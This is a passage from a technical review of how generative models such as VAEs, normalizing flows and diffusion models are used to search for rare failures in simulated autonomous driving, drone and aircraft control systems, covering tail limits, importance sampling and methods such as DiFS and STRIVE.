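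A more flexible decoder can do better, and *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) gives the slope it needs. In one dimension, the increasing map $T$ that turns a density $p$ into a density $q$ has slope $T'(z)=p(z)/q(T(z))$. For the braking example, the slope must be $0.56\sigma$ at the centre and $2.5\sigma$ where the output reaches 5 standard deviations, at $z\approx3.3$. Beyond that, it keeps growing roughly in proportion to $z$. No finite $L$ is enough for the whole tail, but $L=2.5\sigma$ is enough up to 5 standard deviations, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out the hazard.

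The shortage of data is the more immediate obstacle. Only one latent draw in about 2,400 lies beyond $z=3.3$, so a training set of 1,200 scenes probably has no example there to teach the network the steeper slope. Salmona and colleagues cite earlier work that finds that VAE training implicitly limits the decoder's slope, which also makes a steep slope harder to learn.

Jaini and colleagues prove a related theorem for heavier tails, which states that no map of bounded slope turns a light-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one. Here a distribution is heavy-tailed if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda>0$, which is true of the Student-t distribution but not of the Laplace. They tested Real-NVP, a widely used normalizing flow, on a heavy-tailed target with a measured tail coefficient of 0.81, where a larger value means a heavier tail. The flow's Gaussian source and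 its output after training both had a coefficient of 0.15. Several other popular flows, as first implemented, share the limitation.

A hazard can also differ from ordinary driving in kind rather than degree, such as a driver going the wrong way down a motorway, since there is no halfway case between the two directions. Salmona and colleagues' inequality applies here as well. As a constructed example, suppose the hazard has probability 1 in 100,000 under the model and the nearest ordinary scenario is at distance $L$. With $A$ as the hazard and $r=L$, the right-hand side is $\Phi(1-4.26)$, or about 5.5 in 10,000. The model must therefore generate at least 50 nonsensical in-between scenes, such as cars crossing the central reservation sideways, for each wrong-way driver. Dropping the wrong-way driver changes the model's distribution by only 1 in 100,000, so a training procedure that penalises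 nonsensical scenes favours dropping it.

Diffusion models avoid much of this problem. Salmona and colleagues found in experiments that these models could fit well-separated groups while the trained network kept a fairly small slope, because many small steps can stretch space far more than one step can. The replies below discuss whether diffusion models also reproduce heavy tails.

### Likely latent vectors and likely scenes

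Many searches measure realism by the prior density of the latent vector, $p(z)$. As with normalizing flows, the density of the scene also depends on the slope of the decoder. Take $x=e^{z}$ with $z$ standard normal. Then

$$\log p(x)=\log p(z)-\log\frac{dx}{dz}=-\frac{z^2}{2}-z+\text{constant},$$

which is largest at $z=-1$. The likeliest latent value, $z=0$, decodes to $x=1$, but the likeliest $x$ is $e^{-1}$, about 0.37.

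As a constructed example, suppose $x$ is the gap in seconds between a car and the one ahead. A search that penalises low $p(z)$ treats a gap of 1 second as the most normal and penalises a gap of 0.37 seconds, although the model generates gaps most densely near 0.37 seconds.

Using $p(x)$ instead doesn't solve the problem, because a density depends on which variable describes the scene. If the tester describes the same scenes by $y=1/x$, the most likely value of $y$ is also 0.37, which corresponds to a gap of 2.7 seconds. The probability of a range of scenes, such as all gaps under half a second, is the same in every description, so a tester can use it to compare hazards.

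Ranking hazards by latent density can therefore give a different order from ranking them by total probability. In another constructed example with one latent coordinate, hazard A occupies the latent values from 2 to 3 and hazard B the values from 1 to 1.05. The highest latent density in B is 4.5 times the highest in A, but A has a total probability of 2.1%, against 1.2% for B. A search that ranks by latent density returns B and discounts A, even though the model generates A more often.

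Importance sampling avoids this problem. When a normalizing flow maps both the prior and the proposal distribution into scenario space, it multiplies both densities by the same determinant, which cancels in the weight $p/q$. The problem arises when a search uses the latent density alone as a realism score.

### Hazards the search penalises

A hazard that the decoder can produce, and to which the prior gives a fair probability, can still lose out to the search's own objective. Suppose the search minimises the usual compromise between margin and likelihood, here in the form $m(g(z))-\lambda\log p(z)$. A constructed example needs only one latent coordinate. Let the margin be $3-z$ metres, with a failure when it reaches zero. Leaving out a constant, the search minimises

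$$3-z+\lambda\frac{z^2}{2},$$

whose lowest point is $z=1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the search stops at $z=2$, where the car passes with a metre to spare. A tester would conclude that the policy survives the worst plausible case. Yet the policy fails for every $z$ above 3, and the prior gives those values a probability of 1 in 740. The model itself rates the failure as fairly common, and the penalty alone keeps it out of view. Any $\lambda$ above one third has this effect, and nothing in the output indicates that the weight was too high.

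Hard limits on the search can also exclude a hazard. Searches are often limited to latent values between −3 and 3 to keep them near the training data. In this example, a search with that limit misses every failure. It also misses the braking at 5 standard deviations in the earlier example, which begins at $z=3.3$ even with a decoder that reproduces the Laplace distribution perfectly.

### What a failure probability computed under the model is worth

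Some testers want to estimate the total probability of failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for this approach because correct driving is too hard to define for a formal proof. If a generative model produces the traffic, the estimate is the failure probability under the model's distribution $Q$, not the world's distribution $P$.

The usual way to bound the error uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of scenarios:

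$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The scenarios in which the policy fails form one such set, $F$, so $|P(F)-Q(F)|\le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$. This bound is nearly useless for rare failures. In a hypothetical case, a traffic model has a total variation distance of 0.01 from the real world, which would be remarkably good, and the policy fails in one real scene out of 100,000. The bound allows the policy's failure probability under the model to be anything from zero to about 1%, a thousand times the true value.

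In the worst case, $Q$ is the real-world distribution $P$ with all failures deleted and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one. Its distance from $P$ is exactly $P(F)$, which is 0.00001 here. A tester would need hundreds of thousands of scenes to tell $Q$ from $P$ by looking at samples, yet the failure probability under $Q$ is zero. Running more simulations doesn't help, since that only brings the estimate closer to $Q(F)$.

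Likelihood on held-out data is hardly more sensitive. A model that underestimates the probability of a one-in-100,000 hazard by a factor of 1,500, as the Gaussian braking model does at 5 standard deviations, loses on average only $10^{-5}\times\ln 1500$, or about 0.00007, in log-likelihood per scene. That difference is smaller than the noise in any realistic comparison between models.

A useful bound would have to be relative. If the tester knew that the real probability of every part of $F$ was at most $c$ times its probability under the model, then $P(F)\le c\,Q(F)$ would follow. But in the braking example this ratio is already about 1,500 at 5 standard deviations and grows without limit beyond that. Estimating $c$ also requires data from the tail, and the shortage of such data caused the problem in the first place.

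### Richer data, heavier tails and looser penalties

Adding rare events to the training set is the most direct remedy. When Gong and colleagues trained on a mix of real and simulated near misses, 58% of generated scenarios came within three seconds of a collision, compared with 40% for simulated data alone and 35% for real data alone. They tested on roughly 100 held-out real scenes, so the advantage of mixing is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The simulated near misses covered only two manoeuvres, in which one chosen vehicle either cut in or braked hard. The model can vary such hazards and place them in new scenes, but the researchers still had to choose which hazards to simulate.

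Another remedy is to replace the Gaussian noise with heavier-tailed noise. Pandey, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models*, found that standard diffusion and flow-matching models missed the extremes of weather data, so they switched to Student-t noise, which has a single parameter that controls how heavy the tails are. For one-hour-ahead forecasts of vertical wind speed, this reduced the largest gap between the generated and real distributions in the tails from 0.35 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the typical forecast error by about a tenth.

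Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about this approach. In *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose a random noise scale for each draw, so that a few draws spread very widely, and give the network a summary of that scale as input. They report better tails and coverage of small groups than Gaussian flow matching on synthetic data, weather fields and a set of photographs with some deliberately rare classes.

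Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, find no consistent gain from heavy-tailed noise. They bound the errors of two kinds of diffusion model. With heavy-tailed noise, the error from the starting distribution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the error from imperfect training accumulates in proportion to that number. On photographs in which the largest class had ten times as many examples as the smallest, a Gaussian diffusion model recovered 56% of the rare classes' share, compared with 11% and 6% for two heavy-tailed models, one of them from Pandey and colleagues.

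As a control in the same experiments, Cherkaoui and colleagues set the trained network's output to zero and sampled anyway. On synthetic data with 150 dimensions, the Student-t model gave almost the same tails with its network switched off, so its extremes came mostly from the noise rather than the data. A traffic model like this would generate extreme scenes more often, but they would not resemble the extreme scenes that occur in real traffic. With one-dimensional data on wildfire sizes, both heavy-tailed models did learn meaningful tails from the same number of examples, 25,000. So the approach looks most promising when the hazard is an unusually large value of a single quantity, such as braking strength, and least promising when it is a coordinated movement of ten vehicles.

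The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because Cherkaoui and colleagues didn't test Yang and colleagues' method. That method appeared two months later, and part of its gain comes from giving the network the scale of the noise. Cherkaoui and colleagues also trained each final model only once. Neither paper used traffic or robot data.

A prior with heavier tails also changes the search. In the constructed example with the margin $3-z$, suppose a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom replaces the Gaussian prior and $\lambda$ stays at 0.5. The objective becomes $3-z+\ln(1+z^2/3)$, which always decreases as $z$ increases. The search now finds the failure at $z=3$, but then continues to increasingly absurd scenes unless the tester stops it at the first failure.

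Loosening the penalty directly, as STRIVE does for the vehicles most likely to collide, has a similar drawback. When Gong and colleagues ran STRIVE with their own traffic model, 7.0% of vehicles collided, compared with 0.7% under plain sampling. They attribute the loss of realism to weak regularisation by the prior. Their measure penalises any method that produces crashes, because their recorded data contain none. A high collision rate may therefore reflect implausible driving or a successful search for collisions.

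A tester can avoid choosing $\lambda$ by searching for the most likely failure or sampling from the failure distribution. In the constructed example, the most likely failure is $z=3$, whatever the units of the margin. Either method removes the loss that the penalty causes, provided the search can find failures. Neither can find a failure involving a sliding car that the decoder can't draw, and both still rank failures by the model's probabilities, including any errors in them.

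## Controlled comparisons of search on raw inputs and in latent space

The most direct test of latent coordinates is to run the same search algorithm against the same system twice, once on raw inputs and once on latent vectors. Kruse and colleagues did this with importance sampling, and Humeniuk and Khomh did it with a genetic algorithm. In both studies, the latent vectors had no fewer dimensions than the raw inputs, so a smaller search space can't explain the gains. Other researchers have replaced the fixed model with a generator trained on failures as the search finds them.

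### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios too often, from a proposal density $q$, and corrects for this with the weights $p/q$. The weights come from rewriting the failure probability as an average over the proposal:

$$P=\int \mathbb{1}[m(x)\le\epsilon]\;p(x)\,dx=\int \mathbb{1}[m(x)\le\epsilon]\;\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;q(x)\,dx.$$

The tester draws $N$ scenarios from $q$, runs them, and adds up the weights of those that fail:

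$$\hat P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[m(x_i)\le\epsilon]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

In a constructed example, $x$ is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and the policy fails when $x$ exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000. Random testing needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative standard deviation of ten per cent. If $x$ is instead drawn from $q$, a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1, about half of the runs fail, each failure has a weight of $e^{8-4x}$, and about 450 runs give the same precision.

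If the policy also fails when $x$ is below −4, the true probability doubles. Draws centred on 4 almost never land below −4, so the estimate does not change and is now half the true value. Repeated estimates still agree closely, so comparing them does not reveal the missing half.

The ideal proposal is the failure distribution itself, because every draw would then fail and carry the same weight, $P$. Nobody can sample from it at the start, so the cross-entropy method approaches it through repeated refits. Each refit looks for the member of a family of distributions $q_\theta$ that comes closest to the failure distribution. With closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this amounts to choosing the $\theta$ that maximises

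$$\sum_i \mathbb{1}[m(x_i)\le\gamma]\;w_i\,\log q_\theta(x_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $q$ is the proposal that produced the samples. For a single Gaussian, the new centre is the weighted average of the selected samples. In early rounds few draws fail, or none, so the threshold $\gamma$ starts at a level that a fixed share of the margins, such as the lowest tenth, falls below. It then drops with each refit until it reaches $\epsilon$.

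Sequential importance sampling lowers the threshold in the same way but keeps a population of samples between rounds. It copies samples in proportion to their weights, then moves each one in random steps, accepting or rejecting each step so that the population follows the new target distribution.

### One search in two coordinate systems

Kruse and colleagues ran both algorithms on three simulated systems. The outcome consists of three numbers for the wheeled robot, eight for a racecar that drifts around a corner, and twelve for an F-16 fighter. The F-16 starts in a dive, and its collision-avoidance system must level the wings and pull the nose up.

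After training a flow on each system's simulated outcomes, the researchers specified two groups of failures. On the robot these were two unit cubes. For the racecar they picked outcomes with a large yaw angle or an extreme yaw rate, and for the F-16 outcomes with a high pitch or a very low altitude. The latent version fits an ellipsoid around each group in latent space and scores every new latent vector $u$ by its distance from the ellipsoid's centre $\mu$, measured in units of the ellipsoid's shape $\Sigma$:

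$$d(u)=\sqrt{(u-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(u-\mu)}.$$

When there are several groups, the method uses the smallest distance. The comparison version fits ellipsoids to the untransformed points and searches in the original coordinates. Kruse and colleagues had rescaled every state variable to mean zero and variance one, so mismatched units did not handicap this search.

They compared the estimates with a reference from one to ten million separate random runs. The table gives the cross-entropy results, averaged over 100 trials for the robot and the racecar and 20 for the F-16. A relative error of −1 means the estimate is practically zero.

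| System | Search space | Relative error of failure probability | Coverage | Density | Samples until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | latent | +0.46 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 6,600 |
| Robot | original | −0.92 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 9,000 |
| Racecar | latent | −0.04 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 39,900 |
| Racecar | original | −0.96 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 49,900 |
| F-16 | latent | −0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 400,000 |
| F-16 | original | −1.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 900,000 |

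Density is higher when generated failures land where true failures lie close together, and it can exceed one. Sequential importance sampling produced the same pattern, with relative errors of +0.50, −0.05 and −0.66 in latent space and −0.91, −0.95 and −1.00 on the original coordinates.

Both versions used the same algorithm, chosen failure points and number of dimensions, so this is good evidence that a Gaussian search works better in the rounder latent space. Kruse and colleagues also report that samples from the latent search have a higher likelihood under the flow. That measure favours the latent search, because the flow's own latent distribution guides that search. Coverage and density are fairer measures, since they compare the samples with failures from real simulator runs.

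The two searches still target slightly different sets of failures, because an ellipsoid in latent space corresponds to a curved region of outcomes. The ellipsoids may also explain why the latent search overestimates the robot's failure probability, since an ellipsoid drawn around a region of another shape includes extra volume. For example, the smallest ball around a unit cube has 2.7 times the cube's volume.

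The F-16 result resembles the constructed example with the missing half. The latent estimate is 61% too low, but its standard deviation over 20 trials is 0.1 percentage points, so the error is systematic and more samples wouldn't shrink it. Either the flow gives the failure region too little probability, or the ellipsoids leave out part of the region because the researchers built them from a small subset of the training data. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

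### What the flow had already seen

Kruse and colleagues trained the flow on 100,000 runs of the robot, 500,000 of the racecar and a million of the F-16. The failure probabilities were 0.72%, 0.62% and 0.43%, so the training sets should have contained about 720, 3,100 and 4,300 failures. Counting those failures would have estimated the probabilities with relative standard deviations of about 4%, 2% and 1.5%. The latent search's estimates were off by 46%, 4% and 61%, so only its racecar estimate came close to the accuracy expected from counting failures in the existing runs.

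Drawing fewer samples also saves less compute than the sample counts suggest. Checking a sample against the ellipsoids needs no simulator run, so the 400,000 F-16 samples took little compute. Most of the compute went into the million dives simulated beforehand, and the search on the original coordinates also needs prior data to learn which outcomes are likely.

Kruse and colleagues argue that a trained flow is useful when the definition of failure changes but the distribution of outcomes stays the same. But a tester who kept the training runs could recount the failures under the new definition. The flow would be worth training if the new failures were too rare to appear among the stored runs, but the estimate would then depend on the flow's tails, where training has the fewest examples. The experiments didn't test failures that rare, since all three failure probabilities were above four in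 a thousand.

The search also returns less information than failure search usually does. Its samples are outcomes, such as a final position and heading, without the noise that led to them, so an engineer can't replay the samples.

### Drone courses and roads in three search spaces

Humeniuk and Khomh's method, RILaST, did call the simulator for every test. They tested the obstacle avoidance of a drone running the PX4 flight software and the BeamNG simulator's built-in driving agent, which knows the geometry of the whole road.

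They compared searching the raw inputs with searching the latent spaces of two VAEs. The VAEs had the same architecture, but one was trained on 10,000 random valid tests and the other on the 10,000 evolved hard tests. In each space they tried random sampling, a genetic algorithm with custom operators, and a genetic algorithm with standard operators. The custom operators make changes such as adding or removing an obstacle or reversing a road, while the standard ones mix and perturb any list of real numbers.

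Each drone run was limited to 200 flights, which take 13 to 17 hours. Each car run lasted two hours, or roughly 120 to 240 drives. The researchers repeated each configuration ten times and compared the best algorithm in each space.

| Comparison | Drone | Lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| Latent space from hard tests against raw inputs | 3.6 times as many failures | 4.1 times |
| Latent space from hard tests against latent space from random tests | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |
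| Latent space from random tests against raw inputs | no clear difference | 1.7 times |

The last row shows the effect of a VAE trained on random tests, with no information about which tests are hard. On the drone, searching its latent space found 33% more failures than the custom genetic algorithm on raw inputs, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there was no difference from the standard genetic algorithm. On the car, the 71% gain was significant.

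Standard operators are more effective in a latent space. In the random-test latent space, they found 2.2 times as many drone failures and 1.4 times as many car failures as the custom operators did. On raw inputs, the two sets of operators did about equally well on the drone, and the custom ones did better on the car. The standard operators did better in latent space partly because the custom ones don't suit latent vectors, where reversing the order of the numbers has no particular meaning for the decoded road. Still, a tester with a VAE can skip designing operators by hand, and on the car this also found more failures.

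### How much of the gain came from the training tests

In an appendix, Humeniuk and Khomh report results for random draws, which separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the search. On the car, every run that drew random tests from the hard-test latent space found more failures than every run of either genetic algorithm on raw inputs. On the drone, this was true for almost every pairing of a random-draw run with a genetic-algorithm run. Random draws from the hard-test space also beat the best genetic algorithm in the random-test space on both systems.

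So most of the advantage exists before any search begins, and the genetic algorithm adds to it. With standard operators in the hard-test space, every run of the algorithm on the drone found more failures than any run of random draws. On the car, the difference was smaller but still significant.

By contrast, random draws from the random-test model found fewer failures than random raw tests on both systems, and the differences were large and significant. The model was trained on random raw tests, so a perfect model would have matched them. The shortfall could arise if the learned prior softened the extremes of the training data, such as the sharpest bends. The decoder may also have produced invalid tests that couldn't reveal a failure. On the drone, the genetic algorithm only made up for the shortfall.

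The experiment doesn't isolate what the VAE adds, because no baseline starts a raw-input search from the 10,000 hard tests or simply flies a sample of them. The nearest substitute is AmbieGen, an earlier tool that evolves raw inputs and simulates a test only if a quick rule rates it as difficult. For the drone, the rule is the length of the detour, which RILaST also used to prepare its training data. RILaST found 4.6 times as many drone failures as the custom genetic algorithm on raw inputs, but only 1.6 times as many as AmbieGen. On the car, it found three times as many failures as AmbieGen. Knowledge of what makes a course difficult therefore accounts for much of the gain on the drone, while on the car the latent space seems to add something beyond the rule.

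The extra time spent on preparation doesn't explain the gains. For the drone, collecting the hard tests and training the VAE took about as long as 60 to 70 flights. Giving the raw search that many extra flights would raise its flight budget by about a third, far too little to close a 3.6-fold gap. For the car, preparation took about half as long as one run. Preparation is needed only once in both cases, and the same latent space can be used with later versions of the policy because the quick-to-compute rules don't involve the policy.

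### Many failures and varied failures

A search can raise its failure count by finding the same failure many times. Humeniuk and Khomh therefore measure sparseness, the average distance between pairs of failing tests. For the drone, the distance is the angle between the vectors that describe two courses. For the car, it is the number of edits needed to turn one stretch of road into another.

TUMB, which had one of the best results in a 2024 drone-testing competition, found 33% more drone failures than RILaST when each ran 200 flights, but RILaST's failures were 2.35 times as varied. Near-copies of a failure can help an engineer confirm that a weakness is real, but not find unknown ones. In the car tests, RILaST was compared with two finalists from a 2024 competition for lane-keeping tests. It found 3.5 times as many failures as CRAG and 3.7 times as many as RIGAA, with no significant difference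 in variety.

Sparseness is a poor measure of what a search has missed. In a constructed example, failures in two tight clusters one unit apart have an average distance of about 0.5, and so do failures spread evenly over a line 1.5 units long. The clustered set gets the same score even though it could have missed every failure between the clusters. Humeniuk and Khomh also chose to compare the tests rather than how the drone or the car behaved, because the simulator's behaviour varies from run to run. Two very different courses can therefore raise the score even though they may expose the same flaw.

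Checking for missed failures means measuring coverage, which requires a large set of true failures from random testing. Collecting a thousand failing flights would take one simulator about three days if every flight failed, and longer in practice because most random flights succeed. Search with the VAE trained on long detours and sharp bends may well miss failures on courses that look easy, and this experiment could not have detected that.

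### Training the generator on failures as they appear

Delecki and colleagues used simulators fast enough to collect true failures, and in 2024 they proposed a different use for a generative model. Their method, Diffusion-based Failure Sampling (DiFS), needs no recorded scenarios. The tester specifies a distribution $p$ for the disturbances, such as Gaussian sensor noise, and a diffusion model learns to generate the disturbances that lead to failure. It works in rounds:

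1. Draw 10,000 disturbance sequences from $p$, run them in the simulator and record the margins.
2. Set the threshold $\gamma$ so that a share $\alpha$ of the margins falls below it (half in most problems, 30% for the F-16), but never set it below the failure threshold $\epsilon$.
3. Train a diffusion model that takes a margin as an extra input and generates sequences likely to produce that margin.
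4. Ask the model for 10,000 new sequences with margins spread evenly between $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$, run them and add them to the data.
5. Lower $\gamma$ to fit the new margins, retrain on the stored sequences with low margins, and repeat until $\gamma$ reaches $\epsilon$.

The staged threshold comes from the cross-entropy method, but a neural network replaces the mixture of Gaussians, earlier samples stay in the data, and the model receives the margin as an instruction. On a two-dimensional test problem, removing that instruction increased the number of rounds from four to eight.

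Asking for low margins matters most when failures are very rare. If each round only reproduced the half of the previous round that came closest to failure, ten rounds would reach events with a probability of about one in a thousand. The lunar lander, whose noise sequence has 400 numbers, fails once in 1.8 million runs, and DiFS had a budget of 100,000 runs over ten rounds. That many random runs would probably contain no failures, but two thirds of DiFS's samples eventually failed.

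The largest problem has 1,200 dimensions, one for the noise in each of six F-16 measurements at each of 200 time steps. The table compares DiFS with the cross-entropy method, which used a mixture of two Gaussians, and with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to seek the most likely failure. All three methods had the same number of simulator runs, and the figures are averages over five repetitions.

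| System | Method | Share of samples that fail | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander (400 dimensions) | DiFS | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0 | none | none |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| F-16 (1,200 dimensions) | DiFS | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.41 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

A high failure rate doesn't mean a search covers most failures. On the lander, adaptive stress testing produces a failure in 91% of runs but covers 3% of the true failures, because it keeps producing almost the same one.

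The coverage of 0.98 on the F-16 is about as high as the measure goes. Delecki and colleagues compared 1,000 generated samples with 1,000 true failures, and counted a true failure as covered if a generated sample lay closer to it than its fifth-nearest true neighbour. A perfect generator's samples would be interchangeable with true failures, so the five points nearest to any true failure would all be true ones with a probability of $(1/2)^5$, or 3%, and coverage would be about 0.97. The cross-entropy method's coverage on the F-16 varied greatly between repetitions, with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.36.

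DiFS took 7.6 hours on the F-16, compared with 40 minutes for the cross-entropy method and 4.7 days for the random runs that supplied the true failures. It samples failures but does not estimate their probability, because the share of its samples that fail reflects how well it has learned to cause failures. The trained model is also specific to one policy, so after a software update a tester has to check whether the old failures still occur and probably has to train again.

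### Sensor noise at an intersection

DiFS assumes that every run begins in the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by also giving the diffusion model the starting positions and speeds. The car under test crosses a four-way intersection while a second car approaches from the south, north, west or east. The model generates the errors in the tested car's measurements of the other car's relative position and velocity at each of 23 time steps, which makes 92 numbers per run. The margin is the smallest distance between the cars, and the run fails if that distance reaches zero.

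The researchers trained one model for each direction of approach, keeping the lowest tenth of the margins in each round. For the reference, they ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. The 707 million simulations of the southern approach produced 1,028 collisions.

| Approach of the other car | Failures per million random runs | Share of samples that fail: diffusion | Share of samples that fail: cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion | Coverage: cross-entropy |
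|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none |
| West | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 757 | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The diffusion model did far better than the cross-entropy method on the southern approach, where failures are rarest and widely scattered. Its samples failed about 150,000 times as often as random runs, while the cross-entropy method found no failures. In the other three cases, at most 2% of the diffusion model's samples caused a collision. Its gain over random testing was smallest on the northern approach, at about sixfold, and there the cross-entropy method produced collisions 2.7 times as often.

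Wang and colleagues explain the northern result as a trade-off in which the cross-entropy method concentrates on a few common collisions, while the diffusion model spreads its samples over more kinds of collision, so more of its samples produce none. The coverage figures support this. Collecting 1,000 northern collisions would take about 210,000 runs with the trained diffusion model or 1.3 million random runs, but training the model took 90 hours. When failures are as common as one in 1,300 runs and the simulator is fast, a generator saves little time.

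No method could make every sample fail here, because the other car's behaviour and the tested car's destination vary at random. The same sensor errors cause a collision in one run and a near miss in another.

Coverage is weakest for the western approach, where more than half of the true collisions have no generated collision nearby. A generator that learns from its own samples can stop exploring a region that its early rounds missed. Training alone would not have revealed the gap in the western approach, which Wang and colleagues found by comparing the generated collisions with 1,083 collisions from 50 million random runs. They give a single figure for each method and approach, without the spread over repeated trainings, so the small differences in the share of samples that fail for the western and eastern approaches could be noise.

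### What an assumed noise distribution treats as rare

In the intersection and lunar lander experiments, the tester writes down $p$ by hand. This avoids the bias a learned prior can take from recorded traffic, but the results are instead subject to errors in the tester's choice. Wang and colleagues set the level of sensor noise to "ensure a reasonable failure rate", so their failure probabilities don't describe any measured sensor. The variance they state corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6. If this is in the simulator's length units, in which a lane is 0.04 wide, the sensor would be useless, though the software may rescale the noise before applying it.

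The lander shows how a simple noise distribution can assign a very low probability to a common hazard. When Delecki and colleagues examined the noise DiFS generated, they found two groups of failures, which appeared to correspond to constant offsets in the lander's observed position and orientation that made it drift. If the noise is independent from step to step, the chance that the average error over 200 steps exceeds 0.35 standard deviations in a given direction is about 3 in 10 million. The lander's failure probability of 5.6 in 10 million is accurate for the assumed noise, but a real machine with a badly calibrated sensor could routinely fail this way, because the sensor would produce a constant offset on every flight.

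## Attacking driving planners through a variational traffic model

Testers can write a distribution for sensor noise by hand, even if it turns out to be wrong, but nobody can do this for how ten drivers respond to one another at a junction. A search for dangerous traffic therefore has to learn its distribution from recordings. Rempe and colleagues' STRIVE set the pattern for doing this with a variational autoencoder, and Gong and colleagues still used it as a baseline in 2026.

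STRIVE starts from an eight-second clip in nuScenes, a public data set of traffic in Boston and Singapore that gives each vehicle's position twice a second. It leaves the first two seconds unchanged and alters the other six until another vehicle hits the car the planner is driving. The planner receives the exact positions of the other vehicles, so the attack tests prediction, planning and control but not perception.

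### The traffic model

The conditional VAE's prior network and decoder both represent the scene as a graph in which every vehicle exchanges information with every other. The prior network takes past motion, the map, and each vehicle's size and type. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 32 numbers in that vehicle's latent vector $\mathbf{z}^i$.

The decoder then works forward in half-second steps. At each step it outputs a linear and an angular acceleration for every vehicle. A kinematic bicycle model, which simplifies a vehicle to one front and one rear wheel, turns these into a new position, heading and speed. The new states feed into the next step, so a car can respond when its neighbour brakes.

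The bicycle model made the forecasts slightly less accurate. The best of ten predicted paths ended 3.54 metres from the recorded position on average, compared with 3.45 metres when the decoder output positions directly. Rempe and colleagues accepted the lower accuracy to keep the vehicles' motion physically plausible.

With $X$ for the past motion, $\mathcal{M}$ for the map and $Y$ for the future motion, training minimises

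$$\sum_i\|\mathbf{Y}^i-\mathbf{Y}^i_{\text{recorded}}\|^2+w_{\mathrm{KL}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(Z\mid Y,X,\mathcal{M})\,\|\,p(Z\mid X,\mathcal{M})\big)+w_{\text{coll}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}.$$

The last term penalises futures in which vehicles overlap or the recording car leaves the drivable area. The recordings contain no collisions, and this term makes the model even less likely to generate them. Even so, 5.6% of the vehicles in its sampled futures overlap another vehicle.

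### A stand-in for the planner

Gradient search needs to know how the distance between two cars changes when a latent number changes, and a black-box planner provides no such derivative. STRIVE therefore gives the planner's car a latent vector of its own, $\mathbf{z}^{\text{plan}}$, and tunes it until the decoder imitates the planner:

$$\min_{\mathbf{z}^{\text{plan}}}\ \sum_t\|\mathbf{y}^{\text{plan}}_t-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\text{plan}}_t\|^2+\alpha\log\frac{1}{p(\mathbf{z}^{\text{plan}}\mid X,\mathcal{M})}.$$

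Here $\mathbf{y}^{\text{plan}}_t$ is the state of the real planner's car at step $t$, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\text{plan}}_t$ is the decoder's copy of it, and $\alpha$ is very small. In each of 200 iterations, STRIVE decodes all the latent vectors, runs the real planner among the resulting vehicles, makes the copy match the planner more closely, and adjusts the other vehicles' latent vectors to bring those vehicles closer to a crash. A scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes.

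By the end of the search, the decoder's copy of the car was on average 1.23 metres, under a third of a car length, from the car controlled by the rule-based planner that Rempe and colleagues attacked. But a copy in the right place can still react differently from the planner. The gradient depends on how the planner's car would respond if another vehicle came closer, and the decoder learned that response from human drivers, so a planner that reacts very differently from people could mislead the search.

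### The terms that produce a crash

For the other vehicles, STRIVE minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{init}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}$. The adversarial term pulls vehicles towards the copy of the planner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\delta^i_t\,\|\mathbf{y}^i_t-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\text{plan}}_t\|^2,\qquad \delta^i_t=\frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf{y}^i_t-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\text{plan}}_t\|)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s}\exp(-\|\mathbf{y}^j_s-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\text{plan}}_s\|)}.$$

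The weights $\delta$ add up to one and concentrate on the closest encounter, so nobody has to choose the attacker or the moment in advance. As a constructed example, consider a single moment when vehicle A is 3 metres from the planner and vehicle B is 8 metres away. Their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, so the search works almost entirely on A.

STRIVE sets $\delta$ to zero for any vehicle behind the planner, to avoid malicious rear-end crashes. Rempe and colleagues also added a penalty after seeing attackers brake in front of the planner, which made it brake too and get hit from behind by a third vehicle. Many rear-end crashes are the following driver's fault, but a planner that gets hit because it brakes for no good reason is defective, and STRIVE's objective steers the search away from such cases.

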